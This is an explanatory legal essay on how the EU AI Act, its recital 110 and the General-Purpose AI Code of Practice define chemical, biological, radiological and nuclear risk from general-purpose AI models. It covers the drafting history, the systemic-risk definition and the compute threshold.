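# How the EU AI Act and its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice define chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk

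## What the AI Act regulates, and the terms needed to read it

The Artificial Intelligence Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Regulators elsewhere had mostly issued voluntary ethics guidelines and recommendations, but the EU chose binding rules, as the legal scholar Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*. Because the Act is a regulation and not a directive, it applies directly in every member state, without a national law to implement it.

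One chapter of the Act covers general-purpose AI models. It requires developers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to models of that class. One such risk is that a model could help someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon that they could not have developed or used without its help. Specialists use the abbreviation CBRN for the weapons, the materials and the risks. Chemical weapons poison people, biological weapons spread disease or toxins from living things, radiological weapons scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, and nuclear weapons cause harm through a nuclear explosion.

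The EU's definition of CBRN risk is spread across the Act, a voluntary code and documents that companies write for themselves. These texts differ greatly in legal force.

### Systems and models

Most of the Act concerns AI systems, which are roughly finished products and services, and sorts them by use. The European Commission's overview page *AI Act* sets out four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, such as social scoring and scraping the internet to build facial recognition databases. Software that sorts job applications or scores exams is high-risk, and its providers need a risk management system, logs and human oversight before they can sell it, according to the Commission's FAQ on the Act. Chatbots and deepfakes are subject to disclosure requirements. The remaining systems, 85% of the total by an estimate from the time of the original proposal, carry no obligations.

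This scheme sorts by use, but a general-purpose model has no single use. Under the Act, a model is a component that becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different systems. Two unrelated companies may build the same model into a homework helper and a laboratory assistant. Neither company sells its product for making weapons, and the Act's list of banned practices does not include helping someone make them. A law that sorted only by declared use would therefore miss most of the weapons risk, which comes from what the model can do for a person who ignores the declared use.

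The AI Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models. *Recital 97*, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, says the notion of these models should be "set apart from the notion of AI systems". *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a European Commission question-and-answer page from March 2025, explains that the rules for systems depend on the context of use, while the rules for a model apply "regardless of what is or will be its ultimate use".

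The chapter on models sets two levels of duties. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission said in 2025 that a handful of companies provide such models. Releasing a model as open source exempts other providers from some of the paperwork, but not providers of models with systemic risk, because the Commission considers that people can more easily circumvent or remove a model's safeguards once it is open.

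### Provider and AI Office

A provider is the person, company or public body that develops a model, or has someone develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name. This applies wherever the provider is located and whether or not it charges for the model, so a Californian company that offers Europeans a free model in the course of its business is a provider. The Act also regulates deployers, importers and distributors of AI systems, but for models it regulates only providers, so an employer that buys licences for its staff has no duties under this chapter. A company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider if, in the European Commission's view, the modification significantly changes the model. The Commission's rough test is whether the new training used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Using a model internally can also count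 as placing it on the market, at least where that use is essential to a service for third parties or affects the rights of people in the Union.

The AI Office is responsible for supervision. Article 3(47), in the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines the Office as a function of the European Commission rather than a separate agency, and every reference to it in the Act is legally a reference to the Commission. The Commission, which proposed the law, therefore also publishes guidance on it and enforces it against providers.

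### Barriers to entry and uplift

*Recital 110* describes CBRN risk by example, citing "the ways in which barriers to entry can be lowered" for weapons. A barrier to entry is anything a person needs before they can do something, such as knowledge, skill, money, materials or time.

A piano owner who wants to tune it at home needs to know the order in which to set the strings, and needs a tuning lever, a trained ear, a steady wrist and a few weekends. An AI model that explains the order of work removes most of the knowledge barrier. If it can listen through a phone, it may also stand in for the trained ear. The owner still has to buy the lever and practise to get a steady wrist.

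Uplift is how much better a person does with the model than with the other means available. If a library book explains piano tuning just as well, the uplift is close to zero, however fluent the model is. If the book takes a month to work through and the model brings a piano owner to the same point in an evening, the time saved is uplift, even though everything the owner learned was also in the book.

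Recital 110 does not contain the word "uplift" and gives no baseline for "lowered." The term could mean lower than for a person with no help, or lower than for a person with a search engine and a textbook, so the same model could be judged to lower barriers under the first reading but not the second.

### Capability, diligence and causation

To address this risk, a legislature can make legal consequences depend on capability, diligence or causation. Capability means what the model could enable, whether or not anyone has misused it. Diligence means whether the provider looked for dangerous capabilities and acted on what it found. Causation means whether the model contributed to an actual harm.

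One of these facts can be true without the others. A provider that skips its tests has failed in diligence even if the model it releases turns out to be harmless. A very capable model behind good safeguards may never hurt anyone. After an attack, investigators may establish that the attacker used a model but not whether the attack would have happened without it.

The EU texts rest mainly on capability and diligence. Recital 110 concerns capability, since a model can lower a barrier that nobody has yet crossed. Article 55 concerns diligence. It requires the provider to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), and to assess and mitigate "possible" systemic risks. The word "possible" means that the duty applies before any harm has occurred. Safeguards do not take a model out of the regulated class. In the European Commission's view, a well-protected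 model still presents systemic risk, though an acceptable one. A provider that wants to avoid the classification on this ground would have to argue that the model presents no systemic risk even without its safeguards.

Under the AI Act, causation matters mainly for the duty to report serious incidents. The Commission reads this duty as covering events where a model "directly or indirectly" led to death, serious harm or other listed damage. The immediate consequence of such an event is a report to the AI Office. Several US states, by contrast, include the model's causal contribution to mass casualties in their definition of the risk.

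### What each text can do

The Act's articles are legally binding, and Article 55 contains the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Only the EU courts can interpret it authoritatively, as the Commission notes at the start of its questions and answers (reposted by IEU Monitoring, 2024). None of the articles on general-purpose models mentions chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risk, which appears in recital 110.

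Recitals are the numbered paragraphs in the preamble to an EU law, before the first article, in which the legislature gives its reasons. The European Court of Justice held in *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (2005) that a preamble "has no binding legal force" and that nobody can rely on it to depart from the law's actual provisions or to read them in a manner clearly contrary to their wording. In that case, a customs office had demanded that a German company repay an export refund on cheese because the cheese was meant for processing. According to a recital, the refund level for cheeses was calculated for products "intended for direct consumption", and the German court hearing the case asked whether this excluded processing cheese. The Court of Justice ruled that the cheese could qualify if its type and composition fitted a product code in the annex.

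Recitals can help to interpret an unclear article. Official notes to the UK's *European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018* describe the usual method of interpreting EU legislation as starting from the words and, if they are ambiguous, establishing the purpose, for which the recitals are one source. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* questions the reach of a copyright provision in the AI Act partly because the legislators put it in a recital, where it cannot directly create rights or duties.

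So the duty to test for weapons risk comes from Article 55, not from recital 110. The recital is still strong evidence that the legislature meant "systemic risk" in the articles to include CBRN risk, and a provider would struggle to argue otherwise.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting. The Code's Safety and Security Chapter gives a working definition of CBRN risk, based on lowered barriers to entry and increased impact. According to the European Commission, the Code "does not impose obligations". Providers have the same duty under Article 55 of the Act whether or not they sign. A provider that signs, called a Signatory, uses the Code to show compliance, but the Commission's March 2025 answers rule out any presumption of conformity with the Act. A provider that does not sign must explain what it does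 instead and argue that this is adequate.

The European Commission also explains how it interprets the law in its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The guidelines are "not legally binding", and a court could disagree with them, but they will guide enforcement. A provider that ignores them puts itself in dispute with the Commission, which supervises it.

Each Signatory also writes a Framework, which sets out how it assesses and mitigates systemic risks across its models, and a Model Report for each model, which explains to the AI Office why that model's risks are acceptable. It submits both through a confidential platform. Each company sets any CBRN risk thresholds in its own Framework, so they can differ between Signatories.

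### The timetable

*Article 113*, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's edition, sets 2 August 2026 as the general date of application, with exceptions. The chapter on general-purpose models applied a year earlier, but the article on fines for their providers and the chapter containing the Commission's powers of investigation apply only from the general date.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
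| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models begin to apply, including Article 55 |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over these providers begin |
| 2 August 2027 | Models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 must comply |

For a year, then, providers had duties that the Commission could not enforce with penalties. The Commission used that year for technical compliance dialogues, and *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (European Commission) says it intends to keep these as its first tool. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission can also investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines. The fines go up to 3% of global annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

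Parliament and Council amended the Act in July 2026 through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the rules for high-risk systems were postponed to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products. Enforcement against providers of general-purpose models began on schedule.

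The European Commission counts every version that a provider derives from the same large pre-training run (the first and longest stage of training) as one model. A release under a new name in 2026 can therefore belong to a model that reached the market before August 2025 and has until August 2027 to comply. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether it does, because the answer can depend on training details that the provider has not published.

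## 2021 to 2023: how weapons risk entered the AI Act

The AI Act that the European Commission proposed on 21 April 2021 sorted AI by use and had no rules for general-purpose models. In its *Explanatory Memorandum* to the proposal, the Commission promised to intervene only in "concrete situations" where it saw a justified cause for concern or could reasonably expect one "in the near future". It wanted to ban, for example, talking toys that encourage children to behave dangerously, according to the European Parliament's summary of the proposal.

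The Council, where member states' governments negotiate EU laws, took up general-purpose AI before Parliament did. France held the Council's rotating presidency in early 2022 and drafted a definition of general-purpose AI systems, which national officials discussed on 17 May, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. Its examples were tasks such as image and speech recognition. Under the position the Council adopted that December, the Commission would decide in secondary legislation how the rules for high-risk systems should apply to general-purpose ones, as Technology's Legal Edge's *A new approach to regulating AI* (2022) explains. The worry was that someone would build a general tool into a high-risk product, for example image recognition into live facial recognition.

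The Council also excluded military, defence and national security purposes from the law, as Pingen reports. That exclusion depends on a system's purpose, so a customer's question about weapons does not exempt a commercial chatbot.

Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, according to Mondaq's *European Parliament Adopts Negotiating Mandate on European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). The position added a new Article 28b, which set duties for providers of "foundation models", roughly what the final Act calls general-purpose models. Providers would have to register a model in an EU database before releasing it, according to Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models*. They would also have to demonstrate compliance through the model's design and testing. Fieldfisher's *The proposed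 regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI* called the May 2023 version of these duties extremely far-reaching and predicted that, if that version became law, models such as GPT-3 would probably have to leave the market at once.

Weapons do not seem to have motivated either addition. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a 28 November note from its presidency to national ambassadors, compares the two positions and describes both as aiming to share responsibilities more fairly among the companies that build, adapt and use AI. The comparison does not mention weapons, but it is a summary, so either full text may mention them in passing.

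### Washington, Hiroshima and Bletchley

Recital 110 attributes its list of risks to "international approaches" without naming any. The wording makes it possible to identify them.

On 21 July 2023 seven US companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to eight voluntary commitments, according to WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023). The White House published the text in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Where the commitments mention particular models, they apply only to generative models more powerful overall than any then released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In the first commitment, the companies promised red-teaming (adversarial testing) and "significant attention" to five subjects. The first subject was biological, chemical and radiological risks, including how AI systems can "lower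 barriers to entry" for weapons. This wording appears to be the earliest version of the phrase in recital 110.

The companies meant the commitments to last until regulation covering substantially the same issues came into force. The White House announced that it would work with allies on an international code of conduct. According to a fact sheet quoted by Common Dreams, it had already consulted many governments about the commitments, including those of Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan. All five countries belong to the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies whose meetings the EU also attends.

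In October 2023 the G7 published its *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which is also voluntary. The code added nuclear risk, put the four risks in their usual order and added "including for non-state actors", meaning people and groups that do not act for a government. It also added items to the list, including the risk of a chain reaction affecting "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community".

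The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) followed on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, endorsed it together with the EU. The declaration warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and expresses special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology, but it does not mention CBRN risk or barriers to entry. Recital 110 takes a different phrase from it word for word: "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

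The Bletchley declaration may also have influenced how the presidency's draft defined high-impact capabilities, which decide whether a model belongs in the stricter class. The declaration describes frontier AI as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Four weeks later, the draft defined high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models.

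### The negotiations of December 2023

In its note of 28 November, the presidency merged the two positions into a single draft with two tiers of duties, as in the final Act. A model would enter the upper tier if its training took more than 10^26 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) or if it had at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The Commission could also designate models individually. The closest the draft came to mentioning weapons was naming "risks to national security, public policy and public health" as potential consequences.

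France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the models themselves and favoured self-regulation through codes of conduct. They thought the risks lay in the applications, which the Act already covered. Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement* also links the French and German resistance to a wish to protect national champions, and reports that Germany's liberal FDP, then part of the governing coalition, argued for less strict requirements.

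Parliament wanted the law itself to impose duties that applied to a model before anyone built it into a product. The case for this is that a firm building a product on someone else's model depends on the provider for information about what the model can do. The draft therefore required providers to supply that information.

The presidency offered the opponents codes of practice. Providers could show compliance by following a code that the Commission had approved, and those that did not follow one could cite other "self- or co-regulatory instruments". Following an approved code would have given a provider a presumption of conformity, which the Commission has since ruled out for the 2025 Code. The three governments had wanted self-regulation instead of binding duties, but the presidency's offer kept it as a way to meet those duties.

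The final round of talks between Parliament, Council and Commission ran from 6 to 8 December 2023. The agreement, set out in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), kept the two tiers but required evaluation only for models with systemic risk, whereas the November draft had required it for every general-purpose model. It also brought more models into the upper tier by lowering the computing threshold to 10^25 operations, a tenth of what the Council had wanted but still above Parliament's opening figure. Agence Europe reports that the deal also included the exemption for open-source models, except those that pose systemic risk.

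The dispute continued into 2024. Germany announced its support on 30 January, after the FDP dropped its objections. France followed once it had secured regular updates to the threshold. If the threshold rises along with the computing power used for the most advanced models, smaller developers are more likely to stay below it.

Weapons do not appear in these reported arguments, which were about competitiveness, the division of labour between companies, and the choice between law and self-regulation. Nor do they appear in the description of the new tier in the Council's summary of the deal, reposted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World as *Council of the EU summary of AI Act agreement* (2023). The stricter regime described there applies to models with capabilities and performance "well above the average", which can spread systemic risks along the value chain.

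### The wording of recital 110

The CBRN clause was probably added late in the negotiations, most likely in January 2024, when negotiators were aligning the recitals with the articles agreed in December. Its wording was taken from a G7 code of October 2023, so it could not have been in the Council's position of December 2022 or the text Parliament voted on in June 2023. The part of the November draft on general-purpose models does not contain the clause either, although under one draft article providers were already to take "international approaches" into account when helping to write codes of practice. Several recitals in that draft were still placeholders.

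The table compares the clause in the official text of the recital, on the European Commission's website, with its two predecessors.

| Part of the clause | White House, July 2023 | G7, October 2023 | Recital 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | "Bio, chemical, and radiological" | "Chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear" | "chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear" |
| Effect of AI | "systems can lower barriers to entry" | "advanced AI systems can lower barriers to entry" | "barriers to entry can be lowered" |
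| Who gains | No one named | "including for non-state actors" | No one named |
| Activities | "for weapons development, design, acquisition, or use" | "for weapons development, design acquisition, or use" | "including for weapons development, design acquisition, or use" |

The recital follows the G7 version. Both include nuclear risk and lack a comma after "design", and the recital repeats the G7's chain-reaction item, including the odd phrase "an entire domain activity".

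The recital omits the non-state actors but keeps the word "including", which had introduced them. Deleting only "non-state actors, for" from the G7 clause leaves "including for weapons development", the wording in the recital. In the G7 code, the barriers are barriers to weapons, and non-state actors are one example of who might face lower ones. In the recital, weapons development becomes the example, so read literally, the clause also covers lower barriers to other things, perhaps to obtaining dangerous materials for a purpose other than a weapon. This broader meaning is probably an accident of leaving "including" in place, though no known record gives a reason for the deletion.

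Leaving "including for non-state actors" out of the recital has a small practical effect. The phrase never limited the G7 clause to such actors, so the recital covers the same people without it. But the phrase was the clause's only hint about whose barriers matter most. The recital does not distinguish between a model that saves a government laboratory some time and one that helps an amateur, though the two pose different problems.

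The older text confirms that "weapons development, design acquisition, or use" is missing a comma after "design". The White House version of July 2023 lists four activities, with "design" and "acquisition" as separate items, and the White House's updated version from September, *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), keeps the comma. The comma is missing from the G7 code of October, both in the copy on the Japanese foreign ministry's website and in the G7 copy published by Japan's communications ministry. It therefore disappeared before the EU took over the clause, and the EU's drafters copied the mistake.

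Without the comma, "design acquisition" could mean obtaining a design, such as a blueprint. The clause would then name three activities, none of which is buying or stealing a finished weapon. The four-activity reading is more convincing because it matches the source and makes ordinary sense. The choice of reading makes little difference, though, because "such as" and "including" mark the activities as examples.

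The next item in the recital has a similar error. The White House and G7 texts refer to the ways "in which systems can enable" the discovery of software vulnerabilities. The EU's drafters made this clause passive, as they had done with the one on barriers to entry, and dropped the word "which", leaving "the ways in vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use can be enabled". Two faulty clauses in a row suggest that the drafters edited a borrowed list quickly, so it would be unwise to rest a legal argument on the exact wording of either.

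### A list of concerns, without a threshold

According to recital 110, international approaches "have so far identified the need to pay attention to" CBRN and other risks. "So far" leaves the list open, and paying attention is a modest demand. The wording about attention goes back to the White House commitments, in which companies promised to give attention to certain subjects when designing their tests. By September, the companies had to do so only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and the G7 code includes the qualifier "as appropriate".

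The clause thus began as a list of topics for testers, which explains much of what it lacks as a definition. Testers can work out the details with specialists, but a regulator deciding whether a risk is acceptable needs to know how far a barrier must fall, for whom, and how much harm must be possible as a result. Recital 110 contains no threshold, reference actor or casualty figure. The Code of Practice later reworded the clause to supply some of what was missing, and the Act's articles on systemic risk give the clause legal effect.

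The Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* counts biological and chemical weapons among the malicious uses that the Act does not cover directly, because only its general duties on risk management and incident reporting apply to them. This is a fair description of the articles, although recital 110 does name the risk. The institute considers the gap partly deliberate, because developing and using biological weapons was already a crime and legislators did not want to regulate the same conduct twice. That reasoning applies better to a person who builds a weapon than to a company whose model helped, since criminal law usually punishes the person after the fact, whereas the duties on providers are preventive.

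## 2024: the Act's legal test for systemic risk

The Act's articles on general-purpose models do not mention CBRN risk, so it has to fit the general definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65). Under that definition, the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" and have a significant impact on the Union market. That impact can come from the models' reach or from harm to society in general, fundamental rights, public security, safety or public health, whether the harm has already happened or is only "reasonably foreseeable". The definition adds the condition "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain".

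The European Parliament and Council did not change this wording when they amended the Act in July 2026. They also kept the definitions of risk and high-impact capabilities, the exclusion for military uses, and Articles 51, 52 and 55. In the chapter on general-purpose models, they replaced only Article 56(6), on codes of practice. The duties on these models continued without suspension or delay, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

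### Probability and severity

Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The Act gives no formula for combining them and no minimum for either. The choice of method matters for CBRN attacks because they are rare but can be extremely severe. The simplest method is multiplication. For example, if an attack had a one in 10,000 chance each year of killing 100,000 people, the product would be 10 expected deaths a year, the same as for a hazard certain to kill 10 people every year. But Article 3(2) requires only a "combination", so a regulator could still treat the attack as worse, for instance because no health service could cope with it.

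A model can raise the probability of an attack by lowering a barrier to entry, so that more people can attempt one, and it can raise the severity by helping someone who was already capable of an attack to cause a larger one. Recital 110 mentions only barriers, but the definition of risk in Article 3(2) is broad enough to cover both effects.

### Impact on the Union market

Under Article 3(65), a model can have a significant impact on the Union market in two ways. The first is through its reach, meaning how widely people and businesses use it. The second, which fits CBRN risk more naturally, is through negative effects on public health, safety and public security. Those effects may be "reasonably foreseeable" and need not have happened, so the definition does not require an attack or even an attempt. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), which concerns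 a biology model, also relies on these effects and on recital 110 to bring weapons within the definition.

The Act's market test is an odd way to describe a weapons risk. Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, trace the test to the Act's roots in product safety law and its legal basis, Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise rules for the internal market. The test also resembles the EU's definition of systemic risk in finance, which refers to serious negative consequences for "the internal market and the real economy".

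On a narrow reading, only economic harm counts. Hacker and colleagues prefer a wider reading, in which the Union market is a legal order that includes fundamental rights. They are mainly concerned about discrimination, misinformation and environmental damage, whose economic effects may be indirect. For CBRN risk, the two readings usually lead to the same result, because a mass-casualty attack would also close workplaces and disrupt trade.

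The location of the harm could matter more. Article 3(65) refers to the Union market, and Article 55(1)(b) to systemic risks "at Union level". An epidemic that began on another continent could reach Europe within days, but a chemical or radiological attack on one city outside the EU might have little effect on the Union market, even if the attacker used a model on sale there. This limit is unlikely to excuse many providers, though, because a model that could help an attacker abroad could usually help one in Europe too, and the test covers foreseeable harm.

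### One attacker and the value chain

A model's value chain runs from its provider, through the companies that build products on it, to the people who use those products. The Act requires that a systemic risk can be "propagated at scale" along this chain, which is hard to apply to CBRN risk. If someone gets help from a chatbot in a private conversation and then carries out an attack alone, the harm does not pass from company to company.

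A biased model fits the words much better. If a hundred software companies build it into recruitment tools, the same bias appears in every tool and the harm multiplies along the chain. The older, financial sense of systemic risk is similar, since it concerns one bank's failure spreading to others. A provider could therefore argue that a CBRN attack, however severe, is a single act of misuse and falls outside Article 3(65).

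Whether this argument works depends on what has to propagate. In the full definition, quoted in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk and colleagues, 2024), the words "that can be propagated" may refer to the risk or to the negative effects. Hacker and colleagues quote the definition with an extra "and" before these words, which would tie them to the risk, but the official text has no "and" there.

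On the first reading, the negative effects have to propagate. A contagious disease spreads at scale between people, not from a model's provider to its customers. Most chemical and radiological harm would not spread beyond the place of the attack. This reading would therefore cover at best some biological weapons and leave out the rest of CBRN, although recital 110 lists all four categories together.

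The objection is much weaker if it is the risk that has to propagate. Under Article 3(2), risk includes the probability of harm, and a provider increases that probability by distributing the model. Every product built on the model may offer the same help, and every new user is another person who might ask for it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each user has a one-in-a-million chance of seeking such help and succeeding with it. The danger is negligible with one user, but with a million users the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%, even though each attacker still acts alone.

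This is the better reading because it follows the Act's own definition of risk and gives effect to the word "can", which requires only that propagation is possible. It also agrees with recital 110, which can help to choose between two meanings that the article's words allow. In an early draft from September 2025, Hacker and colleagues also conclude that CBRN risks "typically tick all boxes" of the definition. However, they rely on the Code of Practice's list of these risks, and the Code cannot determine what the Act means. Their discussion of CBRN also does not cover the lone attacker.

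The argument from user numbers is weaker for a model with very few users, such as one offered only to a dozen vetted laboratories, because its provider could argue that the risk does not propagate at scale. But the provider might widen access later, and a thief could copy the model without limit. Restricted access is also a kind of safeguard, and the Commission does not accept that safeguards take a model out of the regulated class.

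It is also unclear whether a company can avoid these duties by keeping a model internal. Recital 97, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, contains the exemption for some purely internal uses, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. It does not settle whether a purely internal model can pose systemic risk.

### Help that older models already give

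The words "specific to the high-impact capabilities" pose the other difficulty. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Older and weaker models can also answer questions about chemistry and biology, so a provider might argue that the risk is not specific to the most advanced ones.

Hacker and colleagues distinguish three readings of the requirement.

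| What the definition requires | Result for CBRN risk |
|---|---|
| Only the most advanced models pose this kind of risk | Excluded, because weaker models already pose some of it |
| The most advanced models pose a significantly higher level of this risk | Included if they give attackers significantly more help than weaker models do |
| The most advanced models have the capability behind the risk, whether or not weaker ones have it too | Included, along with risks from ordinary text and image generation |

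They would prefer the openness of the last reading but conclude that the middle one prevails. Article 3(2) treats risk as a matter of degree, and recital 110 describes systemic risks as increasing with a model's capabilities. Article 51 ties high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and computing power, which would make little sense if those capabilities included writing ordinary text. The Commission also assumes in its guidelines that these capabilities are specific to the most advanced models.

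The middle reading brings CBRN risk within the definition, but Hacker and colleagues acknowledge a drawback. If the most advanced models pose roughly the same risk as weaker ones, that risk is not systemic, even if it is high in absolute terms. The baseline therefore rises as weaker models improve. Suppose experts could score a model's help to an attacker from 0 to 100. If last year's models scored 60 and this year's scored 65, a provider could call the difference insignificant. If the next generation scored 70, its provider could say the same, because the baseline would now be 65. The score could climb from 0 to 100 without any single step being large enough to count. Downloadable models make this worse because providers cannot recall the copies.

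The wording of the Act limits this argument in two ways. First, Article 3(64) covers capabilities that "match" those of the most advanced models, so the comparison is with less advanced models, and a provider gains nothing by showing that a rival's leading model gives the same help. Second, Article 3(65) does not say which less advanced models to use, so the AI Office need not compare a new model with its immediate predecessor. If it chose models well behind the frontier, it would count the sum of the small increases from one model to the next.

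The comparison should also leave out safeguards, as the early draft points out, because Article 55 requires them. Otherwise a new model that refuses dangerous requests could appear less risky than an old one that answers them, and its provider would escape the duty to maintain those refusals.

It is also unclear whether "most advanced" means most advanced today. Samuel Carey, a legal scholar, objects that the definition is recursive, because it describes high capabilities only by reference to whatever the highest capabilities are (*Regulating Uncertainty*, 2025). The early draft by Hacker and colleagues calls the "most advanced today" reading the dynamic interpretation. Under this reading, the class could consist of, for example, the top five models in a current ranking. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, might then leave the class within months because competitors had released better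 models, although it could still do everything it could do before. Its provider might also be maintaining it less carefully by then.

The draft favors a static interpretation, under which the reference point is the date of the Act's enactment or a relatively fixed capability level. A model would then stay in the class even after a better one appeared. The draft also argues that the dynamic interpretation would defeat the Act's computing threshold, since a provider whose model exceeded the threshold could always reply that other models had overtaken it. The Commission's guidelines reject a fixed level of high-impact capabilities, though they do not bind the courts.

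The static interpretation suits CBRN risk better, because a dangerous capability does not become safer when another company surpasses it. But a completely fixed level is hard to reconcile with Article 51(3), which requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The most natural compromise is a level that stays fixed until the Commission changes it through a public legal act, so that a competitor's product launch alone would not change the class.

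Hacker and colleagues would rather amend the law so that it defines systemic risk without reference to the most advanced models and sets out separately which providers have duties under Article 55. Whether a provider has those duties could depend on computing power, benchmark results, release date or company size. An older model's help to an attacker could then count as a systemic risk, even if legislators exempted its provider from the duties.

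### Systemic risk in the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, also requires companies to assess systemic risks. This duty applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Article 34 lists the subjects that a company must assess, including illegal content, fundamental rights, elections, public security and public health, but the DSA has no general definition of systemic risk.

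The early draft by Hacker and colleagues places CBRN risk under public security. A platform has to consider whether its service could spread instructions for making harmful substances, help people coordinate an attack or carry propaganda for one. The emphasis is on dissemination. Under a recital of the DSA, illegal content becomes a systemic concern when it spreads "rapidly and widely", which describes a post that a recommendation algorithm shows to millions of people but not an answer that a chatbot gives to one person.

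Hacker and colleagues say that risk under the DSA spreads horizontally, from user to user, while risk under the AI Act spreads vertically, from a model into the products built on it. This helps with the problem of the lone attacker. If the AI Act is concerned with vertical spread, scale depends on how many products and people the model reaches, and the test does not require a private answer to one attacker to spread to other users.

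They also argue that the DSA identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does. A large platform keeps its duties when a more advanced platform appears, and nobody has to show an effect on the Union market, although both laws have the same Treaty basis. This criticism is strongest for harms such as discrimination, which simple models can cause on a large scale. User numbers are a poor guide to CBRN risk, because a model with 100,000 users would fall far below the DSA's threshold but might still give one of them decisive help. The AI Act's focus on capability makes more sense for this risk, although the comparison with weaker models creates a problem the DSA does not have.

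The AI Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA) overlap when a large platform or search engine contains a general-purpose model. Recital 118 of the AI Act presumes that the company has met the corresponding AI Act duties through its DSA assessment, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. Because the DSA covers public security, a search company might claim that it had already dealt with CBRN risk. Hacker and colleagues accept the presumption only where the assessment considers how the model and the platform affect each other. A DSA assessment that looked only at public posts would address CBRN risk poorly, because it would not test what the model can do for a single user.

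### Which models Article 51 covers

Article 51(1) classifies a model as having systemic risk if appropriate technical tools, including benchmarks, show that it has high-impact capabilities. A model also qualifies if the Commission decides, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts, that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact.

Article 51(2) adds to the first route a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total. As a rule of thumb, the total for a language model is about six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the fragments of text the model learns from. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to run the model and about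 four more to calculate the adjustments.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold. Doubling the parameters gives 1.8 × 10^25, which is above it. With 15 trillion tokens, a model reaches the threshold at about 111 billion parameters.

The estimate covers only the main training run. Carey explains that the legal total also includes computation used to improve the model before release, such as fine-tuning, and to generate synthetic training data. The smaller model in the example would exceed the threshold if this extra computation added a little over 11% to the estimate. Carey puts the number of models above the threshold in 2025 at around twenty-five.

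The total number of training operations does not show whether a model could help with a weapon. A provider could replace every specialist text on chemistry and biology in the training data with the same quantity of fiction. The model would probably know much less about weapons, but the number of operations would be the same. Carey makes the more general objection that a model below the threshold can pose systemic risk while one above it poses none. This is a sound criticism of computing power as a measure of danger. The threshold is easier to defend as a way of deciding whose models to examine first, because a provider can estimate the total before training begins, when nobody can yet test what the model can do.

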